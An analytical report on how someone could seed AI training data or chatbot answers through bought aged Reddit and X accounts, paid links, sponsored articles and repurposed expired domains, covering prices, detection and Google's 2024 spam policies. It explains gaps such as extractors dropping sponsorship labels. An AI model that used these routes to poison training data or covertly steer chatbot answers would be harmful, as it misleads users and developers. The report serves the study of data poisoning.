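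The median X account in the 2024 survey cost $17, which was 170 times the price of a verification. For Instagram, the multiple was nearly 3,000. Buyers were paying for followers and content as well as age. Reddit sellers come closer to pricing an account's record alone, because they sort accounts by age and karma.

### Reddit's asking prices

Reddit matters to a seeder because model developers want its text. Reddit's user agreement lets the company use members' posts to train AI models, and it licenses posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). Developers also used Reddit scores to filter some early training data.

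No independent study seems to have measured what Reddit accounts sell for in 2025 or 2026. Beluri and colleagues didn't cover Reddit, and the only current prices come from sellers. A promotional article in Outlook India (2026) quotes one seller's range as $5 for a fresh verified account to $75 for one with up to 13 years of history and more than 5,000 karma. Another seller's bulk prices start at three cents per account. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers, lists a site with asking prices of $2.10 to $40 per account across 11 platforms, including Reddit. An older investigation reported by the Daily Dot put good-quality Reddit accounts at $10 to $150, depending on age and karma.

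Nobody has checked that the accounts on these lists match their descriptions or that customers pay the stated prices. If the first seller's list is accurate, a long history and a high score add about $70 to the price of an account. Even asking prices are hard to find for accounts on forums other than Reddit.

Fake karma may help keep the premium low. Novaknown cites a seller who charges two cents an upvote. If every bought vote counted and added one point, 5,000 karma would cost $100, so a buyer who cared only about the score would have no reason to pay much more for an existing account. In practice many bought votes don't count, because Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

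The rental service charges $79 a month for a 30-day-old account, while $75 supposedly buys one that is 13 years old. The rental probably costs more because the service maintains the account and refunds the customer if Reddit shadowbans it (hides its posts from everyone else without telling the holder). If customers accept that price, they value protection against removal more than age. But the service was still taking names for its first 20 places, so it's not clear that anyone has paid.

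Demand for established accounts is probably rising. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* reports that companies trying to influence chatbots' answers use accounts with established posting histories. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because sellers were posting material for chatbots to pick up. These companies mostly hope chatbots will find their posts when searching for answers, which can happen within days and doesn't require training a chatbot on the posts. But they want the same accounts a seeder would, so they may bid up the price.

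### Rules against selling

X's *Authenticity* (2025), the platform's policy on fake activity, prohibits buying, selling or transferring accounts, even temporarily, which seems to cover renting. Reddit's user agreement of September 2024 forbids members from licensing, selling or transferring an account without written approval.

These rules are hard to enforce because the platform sees little evidence of a sale. A Reddit spokesperson told The Verge that the company evaluates accounts when they are created and looks for coordinated manipulation afterwards. A bought account passed the first check years ago, much as an auctioned domain escapes the spam defences that examine only new registrations. Novaknown adds that Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it already suspects a bot. A human buyer could presumably provide that proof.

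Beluri and colleagues found that 19.7% of the 11,457 linked accounts were no longer active. The inactive share was 48% on TikTok, 46% on Instagram, 19% on X, 6% on Facebook and 5% on YouTube. These figures include accounts that their owners had deleted or renamed, although the researchers describe them as the platforms' success rate in blocking accounts. An account that a buyer renamed straight after purchase could therefore be counted as blocked. The platforms' actual removal rate must be lower than 19.7%, and the differences between platforms may partly reflect how each one handles name changes.

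Renaming does not affect the YouTube study, because every channel keeps a permanent identifier. About 85% of the channels listed for sale still existed after 200 days, and those that had changed identity disappeared no faster than the rest. In a random sample of 1.4 million channels, 3.3% disappeared over roughly 80 days. At a constant rate, the listed channels would have lost about 6% in that time, so a listed channel is perhaps twice as likely to disappear as an ordinary one. This is a modest risk for a buyer. Losing 15% of channels would add about 18% to the cost of each one that lasts 200 days.

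### A new employee or a stranger

Suppose a garden-centre chain has an X account with 40,000 followers. The employee who runs it leaves, and a new employee takes over the password. The account is now used on a different device, perhaps in another city, by someone with a different writing style. In X's data, the first login would look much the same if the chain had instead sold the account to a cryptocurrency promoter.

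X prohibits the second change but allows the first, because its policy lets social media managers run accounts for other people. Reddit's agreement has a similar effect because it lets a person accept the terms on behalf of a company. The company then holds the account, so replacing an employee doesn't transfer it. Followers would expect this, since they chose to follow a garden centre that is still responsible for what the account posts, and most of them never knew who wrote the posts.

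Platforms could look at what the account does next. Cuevas and colleagues count a channel as repurposed if its new name and title have no visible connection with the old ones, and its description neither mentions the former identity nor shares any text or links with it. Only about a third of the channels that changed their handle in early 2025 met this definition. The new employee's channel would not count as repurposed. The cryptocurrency promoter's would, unless the promoter kept the garden centre's name and went on posting about roses between advertisements. An honest company's channel could also count as repurposed if the company rebranded completely.

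After the moderators of r/indieheads caught the record labels, they set up a verification scheme that lets labels take part if they identify themselves openly. Dozens have signed up. A verified label can change its staff without misleading anyone. If it sold the account, the label's name on it would become false, but the moderators would still have to find out about the sale.

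## Paid links and what they cost

The buyer of a paid link does not control the page it appears on. The link's value depends on who controls that page and on whether a search engine can detect that the link was paid for.

### Who controls the page

The cheapest links sit on pages that neither the buyer nor the seller controls. The seller opens accounts on other people's websites and puts the buyer's web address in the profiles, or posts it in comments under articles. The websites' owners never agreed to this and can delete the links.

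In a private blog network, the seller owns the sites. Each order usually becomes a blog post of several hundred words with the customer's link in it. The seller can keep the post online for as long as the customer pays, but the site has only the reputation that the seller built for it or bought with its domain.

Other sellers place links on independently owned sites with the owners' consent. An inserted link is added to an existing online article. A guest post is a new article written by or for one website and published on another. A sponsored article is also new, but an established outlet publishes it as advertising, normally with a label. These categories overlap, since a network can sell posts on its own sites as guest posts on independent blogs.

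### The labels Google asks for

Google accepts paid links as advertising. Its *More ways for you to give us input* (2007) called them "great for advertising and traffic purposes" but no help in calculating PageRank, because a bought link doesn't show that anyone found the page useful. Google's current policy treats paying for links, or for posts that contain them, as spam when the purpose is to raise a page's ranking.

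A site can sell links without breaking this rule if it labels them with the "rel" attribute in the link's code, which readers don't see. Google asks for rel="sponsored" on advertisements and paid placements, rel="ugc" on links that users post, and rel="nofollow" on other links that a site doesn't want to vouch for. Nofollow is the oldest of the three, and Search Engine Journal quotes Google's advice that it is still acceptable for paid links. Acar, in *How to Use rel=sponsored and rel=ugc*, dates the other two to September 2019, when Google also began treating nofollow as a hint rather than an order. Google says it will "generally" not follow links with these labels, so a label removes most of a link's value as a vote, but possibly not all of it.

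The label removes nearly all of a link's value for a customer who wants a higher ranking, so sellers have a strong reason to leave it off. It makes no difference to a customer who only wants visitors. Google's *A reminder on qualifying links and our link spam update* (2021) warns of lower rankings for sites that publish or acquire too many sponsored and guest posts without the label.

These labels are separate from the words that tell readers about a payment, such as "Paid content", and a page can have either without the other. Torossian (2026), in *Sponsored Content Labels*, checked 12 sponsored articles from *Entrepreneur*, *The Guardian* and *Decanter* for a public-relations trade site. All 12 named a commercial partner, and 10 used explicit sponsor wording. Torossian also found an article labelled "sponsored" in a site's list of articles but only "partner" on its own page, so a crawler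 that downloads just the article would get the weaker word.

### An experiment with twelve orders

The best test of whether bought links work is now old. In *Purchased Fame*, Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) bought links from 12 services for a total of $427, probably in 2017 or a little earlier, and pointed each order at a different website. To get sites that looked genuine, they registered 12 recently expired domains and restored an old version of each from the Internet Archive. They then left the sites unchanged for at least four months so that any effect of the new registration could settle.

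| Price | Orders | What the sellers delivered | Links reported per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 4 | Mostly links in fake user profiles; one set of network posts | 26 to 74 |
| $24 to $30 | 4 | Posts on private blog networks | 5 |
| $59 to $86 | 4 | Network posts, in some cases with guest posts, comments or homepage links | 7 to 281 (one seller gave no figure) |

For three months after delivery, the researchers recorded each site's scores from Moz and Majestic, along with its position in Google and Bing for three relevant searches. Majestic's Citation Flow, which estimates the power of a site's links, did not appear to rise for the eight cheaper orders. It rose for the four most expensive, but within two months it had fallen below its starting point for three of them. Moz's Domain Authority followed a similar pattern, although it did not rise for the two sites that gained the most Citation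 Flow.

Even the sites with the four most expensive orders did not appear to rise in Google's rankings, and two of them fell. Google may have recognised the links and penalised the sites. The ranking data has gaps because Google sometimes blocked the researchers' automated searches.

On Bing, four sites went from outside the top 50 to first place. Their links had cost $6, $30, $30 and $59. The $59 purchase apparently helped on Bing but hurt on Google, where that site was one of the two that fell.

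The experiment had no control site without bought links, and Bing might have raised some of the sites anyway as it rediscovered their restored pages. Each seller was tested on only one site, so a good result could reflect either the seller's quality or luck. Van Goethem and colleagues say the sample is too small for general conclusions, and both search engines have changed a great deal since. Still, four of the twelve sites jumped from outside the top 50 to first place, which is hard to attribute to chance alone.

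The brief rise in the commercial scores helps sellers because customers who check soon after delivery see an improvement. The researchers also suggest that some customers reorder when the effect fades. In a later scan, the average customer had links from about 14 network sites, although most of the researchers' own orders for network posts had delivered between 5 and 16.

### Networks built on used domains

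That scan started from the networks that had filled the researchers' orders, followed their links to other customers, and then looked for more sites linking to those customers. A classifier labeled 3,552 of the 52,777 sites as network sites. Registration records suggested that 78% of the network sites had once belonged to someone else, compared with 48% of the other sites.

Both percentages are upper bounds, because the researchers counted any change in the registrant's details as a change of owner. An owner who switched on a privacy service would look like a new one. More than half of the network sites used such services, so if the other sites used them less, some of the 30-point gap may not reflect real changes of owner. But the gap is consistent with what the operators say, which is that they look for domains that already have links from unrelated sites.

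A network buys a domain once for its residual trust, then sells many links from it. The mid-priced orders cost about $5 or $6 per post, and the typical network site linked to a new domain about every two days. If each of those links sold for $6, a site brought in about $90 a month before writing and hosting costs. At that rate, it would earn back Dynadot's median domain price of $18.87 in a week, but it would need two and a half years to earn back the $2,700 that Sable Squirrel apparently paid on average. The comparison is rough because the link prices are much older than the domain prices, but it suggests that networks selling posts at these prices had to buy mostly cheap domains.

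Van Goethem and colleagues estimated the income of two providers by counting new customers over a month and assuming each bought the cheapest package. For SEO Ways, they counted 796 customers at $150 and reported a total of roughly $110,000, although 796 times $150 is $119,400. They estimated its running costs at about $6,000. For Marketing1on1, they multiplied 3,520 customers by $49 to get $172,480, and estimated a profit of about $140,000.

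The Marketing1on1 figure may be too high. The paper describes the 3,520 as links to new customers, and every package included at least ten links. The researchers monitored only 266 of the network's roughly 1,544 sites, so they would have seen only one or two of a typical customer's ten links. If the 3,520 were separate links, the whole network would have created about 20,000 that month, enough for some 2,000 packages worth $100,000. That would still be a large business, even though the posts had no visible effect on a site's position on Google.

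### Asking prices in 2025 and 2026

All the recent price surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. The largest are from BuzzStream, which makes software for contacting journalists and website owners. It argues that customers should earn coverage through public relations instead of buying it, and that argument is stronger if paid links are expensive and of poor quality.

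BuzzStream's 2026 study *The Cost of Guest Posts, Based on 500k Sites* covers 257,267 sites on a link marketplace. The average guest post cost $461 through a typical vendor. BuzzStream uses the lowest price any vendor quoted, $295, as the price of buying directly from the site, but this may still include a markup. Its companion study, *The Cost of Link Insertions, Based on ~420k Sites*, found inserted links for sale on only about 15% of the sites in the same database, at an average of $179.

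Both studies sort sites by Domain Rating, a link-based score from Ahrefs that runs up to 100. They also use Ahrefs' estimates of search traffic to define a "high-quality" tier and a "top tier", which requires a rating of at least 81 and 100,000 visits a month.

| Type of site | Inserted link | Guest post through a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | $179 | $461 |
| Domain Rating 0 to 9 | $113 | about $200 |
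| Domain Rating 80 or more | $461 | about $3,000 |
| High-quality tier | $615 | $3,130 |
| Top tier | $778 | $6,018 |

BuzzStream attributes the difference between the columns mainly to the work of writing and publishing an article. That could explain a gap of $90 at the bottom of the table, but hardly one of more than $5,000 at the top, since a few hundred words cost about the same to write for any site. Part of the gap may arise because only 29 top-tier sites sell insertions, and they may be the less selective ones. The rest is presumably what a respected site charges for putting its name above a whole page of someone else's text. An inserted link adds at most a few words, so the relevant prices for a seeder are in the right-hand column.

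Established news outlets are even more expensive. The 413 top-tier news sites averaged $7,209 through a vendor, and the most expensive placement cost over $125,000. BuzzStream's summary wrongly gives $7,209 as the price for all top-tier sites. Most sites that sellers label as news are much cheaper and much lower in quality. The marketplace lists 39,399 "news" sites, including a phony one called BuzzStream, and about 91% of those with full data fall into the lowest tier. Across the whole market, almost 40% of sites have no measurable search traffic.

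A few very expensive sites pull all these averages up. The Website Flip's *My Favorite link building Marketplaces* gives an average price of $382 and a median of $235 for one link seller, Loganix, across 10,378 sites. If BuzzStream's data are similarly skewed, a typical guest post costs less than $300 even through a vendor.

Asking prices may also be well above what customers pay. Adsy, a guest-post marketplace, analysed offers on 37,542 sites, and Reporterzy.info's *Costs of link building are way overestimated. A major analysis by Adsy* reports large gaps between asking prices and what customers paid. The average price rose from $238 for sites with the lowest ratings to $1,008 for those rated 71 to 80. Adsy earns money when people buy guest posts, so it benefits from telling them that prices are lower than they think. BuzzStream has the opposite interest, yet the two surveys give similar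 prices at the bottom of the market, which makes those prices more believable.

Tsybuliak's *Link Building Pricing and Cost in 2024*, updated in December 2025, reports that the price search specialists consider acceptable for one high-quality link averages $508.95. Tsybuliak runs Editorial.Link, an agency that sells link building. In BuzzStream's *How Much Does Digital PR Cost in 2025?*, respondents put the average cost per link from earned coverage at $597, most of which presumably pays for staff time.

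BuzzStream's new average price for a top-tier guest post is more than six times its previous one, which was about $965. But the new study covers nearly ten times as many sites, including some that charge tens of thousands of dollars, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. BuzzStream thinks that demand has risen as well, but its figures can't separate the effect of demand from that of the larger sample.

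### Paying for mentions in AI answers

As on Reddit, some of the new demand comes from companies that want to influence chatbots' answers. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, or GEO. A chatbot can pick up a company's name from an article that doesn't link to the company, so customers now pay for mentions as well as links.

Search Engine Land's *The paid brand mention problem in GEO* describes offers that the marketing adviser Gaetano DiNardi saw while auditing agencies. In one, a publisher wanted $250 to add a client's name to a page, which the client would pay on top of the agency's regular fee. Other agencies sold mentions on private blog networks for 10 to 15 times the price of a typical link. DiNardi writes that many sites add paid mentions without telling readers, which may break American advertising law, and that there is no substantial evidence that paid mentions make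 chatbots name a company more often. DiNardi sells competing advice, but the offers he describes are specific.

Brands pay for sponsored content and links even though the effect is uncertain. Stacker, which distributes sponsored content from large brands to thousands of publishers, has grown quickly. Its chief executive told Axios (*GEO drives new brand-media deals*, 2026) that annual recurring revenue rose from about $1 million in January 2024 to nearly $10 million in March 2026. Until the summer of 2025, most customers wanted to reach readers or get links from news sites. Since then, he said, interest in AI answers has been "a huge tailwind".

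Publishers have started selling the same thing directly. *The Daily Mail tests GEO with brands ahead of AI visibility product* (Davies, 2026) reports that the newspaper is running 12 to 15 tests. Its staff track the questions a brand's customers might ask, check which sources the chatbots cite, and write branded articles to fill the gaps. In one early test, a personal finance brand's visibility rose from about 50% to nearly 75%. The newspaper chose which result to announce, and Davies mentions no comparison group, so the figure is weak evidence of what a typical customer would get. Programmatic Spain's *El GEO ya está entrando en el negocio de los publishers* reports that Future, Time and Ziff Davis also include AI visibility in their sales offers, and that it is hard to measure the effect or how long it lasts.

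Chatbots don't seem to cite much openly labelled advertising. GetCited, a Berlin agency that places comparison articles for its clients, examined 106,758 citations in answers to English shopping questions. *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 25.4% led to pages that disclosed a commercial interest. Most of these pages earned commission on sales through their links, and at most 1.8% of all citations led to pages with advertising labels. GetCited could not count undisclosed paid mentions.

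Time magazine has gone furthest. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that Time has kept plain-text copies of its pages for AI systems since June 2026 and now sells advertisements in those copies. The advertisements are questions and answers about the sponsor, labelled "sponsored content". Ally Bank is among the first customers. Time says it charges a premium but won't disclose the price.

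Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, tested the system by requesting the same pages under the names of different crawlers. Requests made as OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers received the plain-text copy, and about a quarter of the pages contained an advertisement. On those pages, the advertisement came before the article and made up 41% to 70% of the data. Requests made as Google's search crawler received the ordinary page, and those made as Common Crawl's received an error.

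For a seeder, the important name on Lane's list is GPTBot, which collects training material for OpenAI. *Бренды платят за влияние на ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) describes an earlier test in which the developer Vincent Schmalbach found that Time's site blocked GPTBot. Lane got the same result at first, then switched to different software and received the page with its advertisements. Lane concluded that the first program had triggered the site's defences and that Time had no policy against GPTBot. Both testers were only using the crawler's name, so Time's site may treat the real GPTBot differently. OpenAI may also discard the advertisements before training.

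### A labelled sponsored article

If a bank pays a magazine for an article about savings accounts and both follow the rules, the magazine prints "Paid content" above the headline and adds rel="sponsored" to the link to the bank. Readers then know who paid, and Google gives the link little or no weight when it ranks the bank's site.

A curation pipeline reduces the same page to plain text, which normally removes the link's code, including the rel label. The words "Paid content" may also disappear, depending on the extraction software and how the magazine built its page.

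Trafilatura is a widely used extractor for "retaining the desired content while discarding the rest" (Barbaresi 2021, *Trafilatura*). *CompiledXpaths*, the documentation of a version in another programming language, lists five patterns for finding the main part of a page, which the program tries in order until one matches. The program also has a list of things to remove, including navigation, footers and advertisements. A label above the headline may well lie outside the selected part and be lost. If the magazine opened the article with "This article was paid for by the bank", the program would most likely keep that sentence.

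Another common type of extractor, which also produces the clean reading view in some web browsers, checks the names that designers give to the parts of a page. It removes parts whose names contain words such as "banner" or "sponsor", unless the name also contains a word such as "content" or "article". It would therefore remove a label in a part called "sponsor-note" but keep one in a part called "sponsored-content". These rules can also remove the whole article if the designer used the wrong name for it. If very little text is left, the extractor tries again with looser rules, which may bring back both the article and the label.

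So the bank's prose can easily reach a training set without its advertising notice, even if the magazine hid nothing from readers. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. A buyer who wants a higher Google ranking has to keep the payment secret, but a seeder could disclose it to every reader and the text could still enter the training set under the magazine's name, looking like journalism. At BuzzStream's prices, an article on a top-tier news site would cost several thousand dollars.

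Time's plain-text advertisements avoid the extraction problem because the label is part of the text that crawlers receive. But the label appears only once, at the top of a block that can run to 20 kilobytes, or several printed pages. Lane points out that if a system splits the page into shorter passages, some from the middle of the block will contain the bank's answers without the label. AI search tools commonly split pages this way. A training pipeline that kept the page whole would also keep the label, so the model's training text would at least include the words "sponsored content" before the bank's claims.

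## Google's 2024 rule against expired domain abuse

Google tried to stop people profiting from expired domains more than twenty years before it wrote a rule about them. GoogleGuy (2003), in *Good news about expired domains*, told site owners on the forum WebmasterWorld that Google would reset a domain's authority when it expired, even though old links to the domain were still on the web. Google engineers shared the name GoogleGuy, and Search Engine Journal reports that Matt Cutts was usually the one using it.

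Google aimed the reset at new owners. When forum members worried about losing years of links through a forgotten renewal, GoogleGuy replied that Google checked for owners who let a name lapse by accident and registered it again. Members soon reported errors. One said that re-registered sites got no credit even for links they had gained under the new owner. Six weeks later, another complained that many expired domains still ranked on their old links.

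### What Google had confirmed before 2024

Names auctioned before deletion seem to have escaped the reset. Domain Name Wire, a trade blog, reports that its writer put "pretty crappy content" on used domains in about 2004 and briefly earned over $1,000 a day from advertising. By this account, Google then became a registrar to get registration data and began to devalue names that had been deleted. Registrars later started transferring expired names straight to auction winners, which left the registration date unchanged and defeated Google's method. The blog says that Vint Cerf, a Google executive, acknowledged this at a conference in 2006. If that is right, the reset had the least effect on names that people wanted enough to bid for.

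Google also patented a method that doesn't depend on registration dates. The patent, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Updated Google Patent Hints At Linkage Penalties and Site Expiry* (2008), describes comparing a page with the wording of the links to it. If old articles link to a site with the words "drug policy blog" and the page now offers football streams, the domain has probably changed hands, and the search engine can ignore links from before the change. This would work for auctioned names too, but Google may never have used it, since companies patent many things they don't use.

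Internal documentation leaked in 2024 suggests that Google at least stores data about expired domains. HexDocs' *GoogleApi.ContentWarehouse.V1.Model.RegistrationInfo* lists fields for when a domain was last created and last expired, and HexDocs' *GoogleApi.ContentWarehouse.V1.Model.AnchorsAnchor* includes a marker for links that involve an expired domain. Neither page explains what Google does with this information. Search Engine Journal's *Google Data Leak Clarification* warned that people were using the leak to confirm what they already believed, and that the documents relate to a Google Cloud product for storing and searching files.

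In public, Google mostly discouraged people from buying expired domains. John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, said in November 2021 that a site whose content had been gone for a couple of years would be "essentially starting over". *Understanding Google's March 2024 Updates* (Taylor and Esmikhani, 2024) quotes him adding that it usually makes no sense to buy expired domains in the hope of a bonus. He repeated the warning a year later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's John Mueller* (2022). But Mueller also called the abuse of unrelated expired domains "sometimes a bit tricky" to find, and Search Engine Journal reports that he told an audience, "I don't think we always get it right".

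Google had therefore confirmed that it reset some domains and sometimes made mistakes. The other evidence comes from people in the trade. Patrick Stox, an adviser at the search-data company Ahrefs, said in a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana that Google had never clearly answered whether old links start counting again for a new owner. He thought they probably do if the same sort of content returns, but probably don't if a technology site becomes a food blog.

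A domain's past can also hurt an honest buyer. Search Engine Journal's *Google Explains Expired Domains And Ranking Issues* describes a company that built its site on a domain once owned by a bankrupt firm of the same name. Google had indexed the new site but didn't show it even in searches for the company's name. Mueller said the old state of a domain sometimes takes a long time to be "shaken off". The article suggests this sounds like the reset of 2003, but Mueller did not confirm that.

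### The conditions of the rule

On 5 March 2024, Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a spam policy on expired domain abuse. The policy applies when someone buys an expired domain name and repurposes it "primarily to manipulate Search rankings", using content "that provides little to no value to users". Google's current policy has the same definition. A site must meet all four conditions in the definition to violate the policy.

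The rule applies only to names that have expired. Google doesn't define "expired", which traders use both for names past their expiry date and for names the registry has deleted. In its ordinary sense, the word includes names that registrars auction during the grace period, so the rule, at least as written, closes the gap that Cerf is said to have acknowledged. It does not cover buying a site that is still running. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) lists the titles of a company that buys news sites and turns them into AI content mills. Around 2014, a reader of Domain Name Wire predicted that buyers would move to live sites if Google cracked down on expired ones.

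The rule applies only if the buyer also repurposes the name. All three of Google's examples involve an obvious change of use: affiliate content (which earns commission on sales) on a former government agency's site, commercial medical products on a former medical charity's site, and casino material on a former elementary school's site.

The third condition concerns the buyer's main purpose, which Google can only infer. The announcement gives one clue by saying that people who abuse expired domains generally intend visitors to find the sites only through a search engine. A site with a newsletter and regular readers would therefore be easier to defend. Google also said that this kind of abuse "isn't something people accidentally do".

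Finally, the content must have little or no value to users. This condition protects many buyers who openly want the links. Suppose a furniture retailer buys a defunct rival's domain purely because newspapers link to it, and builds an excellent online shop there. The owner wants higher rankings, but the content is useful, so the site falls outside the definition. In its announcement, Google says "It's fine to use an old domain name for a new, original site", provided the site is designed to serve people first.

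The permission doesn't mean the shop will benefit from the newspapers' links. Google can treat a site as legitimate and still ignore every link from before the sale. The 2024 rule defines when a site on an old domain counts as spam, but not when the old links count toward its ranking.

### The rules on scaled content and site reputation

Google announced two other spam policies on the same day. The one on scaled content abuse covers generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. It replaced a rule against automatically generated text, and it applies whether people, software or both produced the pages. It also applies whatever the domain's history, so it can cover a brand-new domain or a live site that has changed owners.

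The policy on site reputation abuse, which took effect on 5 May 2024, concerns pages that a third party publishes on someone else's established site. It therefore covers rented reputation, including some of the paid articles that link sellers offer. Google explains in the current policy that such pages can rank well because it generally assumes that each page, including a new one, matches the overall quality of the other pages on the domain. The buyer of an old domain presumably hopes to benefit from the same assumption.

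At first, a publisher could avoid the site reputation abuse rule by supervising the third party's work. Google withdrew that defence on 19 November 2024 in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024). It had reviewed licensing deals, partial ownership and other arrangements, and decided that the practice was exploitative however much the host was involved. Google still allowed advertising meant for a publication's own readers.

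Publishers complained to the European Commission. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the EU's monitoring showed that Google was demoting news sites when they included content from commercial partners. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that from 30 August 2026, manual actions under the policy would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area. Google may instead treat the affected section as a separate site there, and over time that section has to rank on its own merits.

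Google also clarified its criteria, which again take supervision into account. Reviewers everywhere now consider whether the host contributed enough input or editorial oversight for the content to count as part of its site. For example, Google says it is unlikely to act against a coupon section that a publisher runs with a specialist partner if the publisher takes responsibility for the section and fits it into the rest of the site. These changes do not affect the rule on expired domains, which has no European exception.

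### Applying the definition

A school's domain that now promotes a casino is easy to classify under the four conditions, but other uses of old domains are harder.

| Use of the old domain | Expired name? | Repurposed? | Mainly to manipulate rankings? | Little or no value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School site becomes a casino site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Hairpin, refilled with machine-written articles | Presumably | Yes | Probably | Probably |
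| TUAW, refilled with machine-written articles | Doubtful | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Old site faithfully restored, with new advertising | Yes | Doubtful | Perhaps | Doubtful |
| Charity's site becomes a site for sincere advocacy | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |

The Hairpin, a women's website that stopped publishing in 2018, reappeared full of machine-written articles in early 2024, shortly before Google announced the rule. WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business* identifies the new owner as Nebojša Vujinović. The use of AI doesn't decide the case, because Google objects to pages without value however they were made. A site that mass-produces clickbait under a defunct site's name is very close to Google's description, though an owner could argue that some readers enjoy the articles. The scaled content rule would probably apply as well.

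TUAW, an Apple news blog that closed in 2015, came back in mid-2024 with machine-written articles under the names of its former writers. The new owner said it had bought the domain from Yahoo. If so, the domain had not expired in the ordinary sense, and the expired domain rule, read strictly, would not cover the site. The scaled content rule would still apply, so the gap may matter little in practice for such sites.

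A revived publication can also contain good work from before its revival. The Washington Independent, a politics site from the early Obama years, returned with its archive and a stream of new material that didn't appear to be written by people. Willison (2024) quotes a former contributor who found one of their articles, more than ten years old, credited to someone who had probably never existed. Nieman Lab (2024) names the contributor as Lydia DePillis, by then a *New York Times* reporter. The archive gives the site some value to users, but it is hard to see how that would excuse the new pages.

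A faithful restoration is harder to judge under this rule. Suppose a buyer brings back a gardening club's old site word for word and adds advertisements. The advice on roses is as useful as before, and the domain serves the same purpose. Google's separate policy on scraping may fit better, since it covers republishing other sites' work to manipulate rankings without adding anything of value. The buyer has probably infringed the club's copyright too. According to the TechCrunch article, some buyers restore a site and then change it once Google has accepted it as the original. The domain would count as repurposed only after that change.

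Suppose a river-conservation charity closes, and a campaigner buys its lapsed domain to publish forty well-researched essays in favour of nuclear power. If the campaigner is writing for readers, Google expressly permits the site, even though it might annoy the charity's supporters, because it is new, original and meant for people.

If the campaigner is a seeder, the essays are meant mainly for a training crawl, and it hardly matters whether anyone reads them. The permission then fits less well, because the site isn't really designed to serve people first. The prohibition doesn't fit either, because two of its four conditions are missing: the seeder isn't trying to rank highly on Google, and the essays are useful to anyone who finds them. Even Google's closest example involves someone selling products on a medical charity's old domain.

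Other parts of Google's policy could still apply. Its general definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in Google Search, so it might cover a seeder who hoped to influence those responses. A seeder who pretended to be the charity could break the policy on scams, which covers attracting visitors on false pretences. Google also reserves the right to act against any spam practice it detects, listed or not. Thousands of generated essays would probably look like scaled content abuse, although that rule too depends on an intention to manipulate rankings. A modest site that was honest about its new owner and published good essays would probably break none of these rules.

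### Enforcement

Google enforces the rule partly through automatic systems that run all the time. It calls an occasional notable improvement to these systems a spam update. A human reviewer can also impose a manual action. In either case, the site may rank lower or disappear from the results. Since May 2024, the public has been able to select expired domain abuse on Google's spam report form, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024). Google says it uses such reports to improve its detection.

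Google notifies a site's owner of a manual action through Search Console, its service for people who run websites, and the owner can ask for reconsideration. If an automatic system demotes the site, the owner usually has to comply with the rules and wait. Search Engine Roundtable (2024) reports that recovery can take many months. Stox says that penalties can also pass to the next owner, who may put up a new site on an expired domain, find that nothing ranks, and then discover the old penalty in Search Console.

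The first spam update under the new rule began the day Google announced it. Google's status dashboard lists the dates of the updates up to August 2026, and *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the dates for September.

| Spam update began | Time to complete |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2024 | 14 days, 21 hours |
| 20 June 2024 | 7 days, 1 hour |
| 19 December 2024 | 7 days, 2 hours |
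| 26 August 2025 | 26 days, 15 hours |
| 24 March 2026 | 19 hours, 30 minutes |
| 24 June 2026 | 2 days, 1 hour |
| 18 August 2026 | 2 days, 16 hours |
| 24 September 2026 | Nearly 14 days |

*Google December 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google announced another spam update in December. That made five in 2026, up from one in 2025. The increase doesn't measure how much stricter Google has become about expired domains, because an update can change the treatment of any kind of spam. Google described the September update only as "a normal spam update", although Schwartz thought its impact was considerable.

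Microsoft's search engine, Bing, may not have an equivalent rule. Microsoft rewrote its guidelines for site owners in February 2026, and Search Engine Journal describes new or expanded sections on keyword stuffing, text designed to trigger AI citations, and attempts to interfere with the language models behind Bing and its AI assistant, Copilot. Bing may also leave out large amounts of content produced without editorial review. Neither that article nor Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) mentions expired domains, but neither claims to cover every clause. Bing's general penalties are similar to Google's. A site that breaks the guidelines can lose visibility in search, become less eligible as a source for Copilot's answers, or disappear from the index.

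A difference between Google and Bing would not be surprising. In the link-buying experiment by Van Goethem and colleagues, some restored expired domains reached first place on Bing but not on Google, although the experiment took place years before either company adopted its current policy.

### Effects on spam and on prices

The evidence that the rule reduced expired domain abuse is weak. Google would not tell Search Engine Roundtable what share of searches the March 2024 spam update affected. Taylor and Esmikhani, who work for a search marketing agency, saw some sites on apparently resurrected domains do worse in Google Search, but they don't say how many sites they examined or how many were unaffected.

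Google did publish one figure that is sometimes mentioned alongside the new rules, a 40% reduction in low-quality, unoriginal content in its results. The original statement, quoted by Nieman Lab, was a forecast of the combined effect of the core update (a broader change to Google's ranking systems) and work going back to 2022. The core update began on the same day as the spam update and took 45 days, so either one could have caused a site on an old domain to lose visitors that spring.

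People still put poor content on old domain names. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm*, found that CambridgeAnalytica.org had become an AI-powered content farm more than two years after Google announced the rule. The name once belonged to the political consultancy at the centre of the Facebook data scandal. Few names have a worse reputation among people, but a great many pages mention it. This case shows that the rule hasn't deterred everyone, but not that the site ranks well or makes money for its owner.

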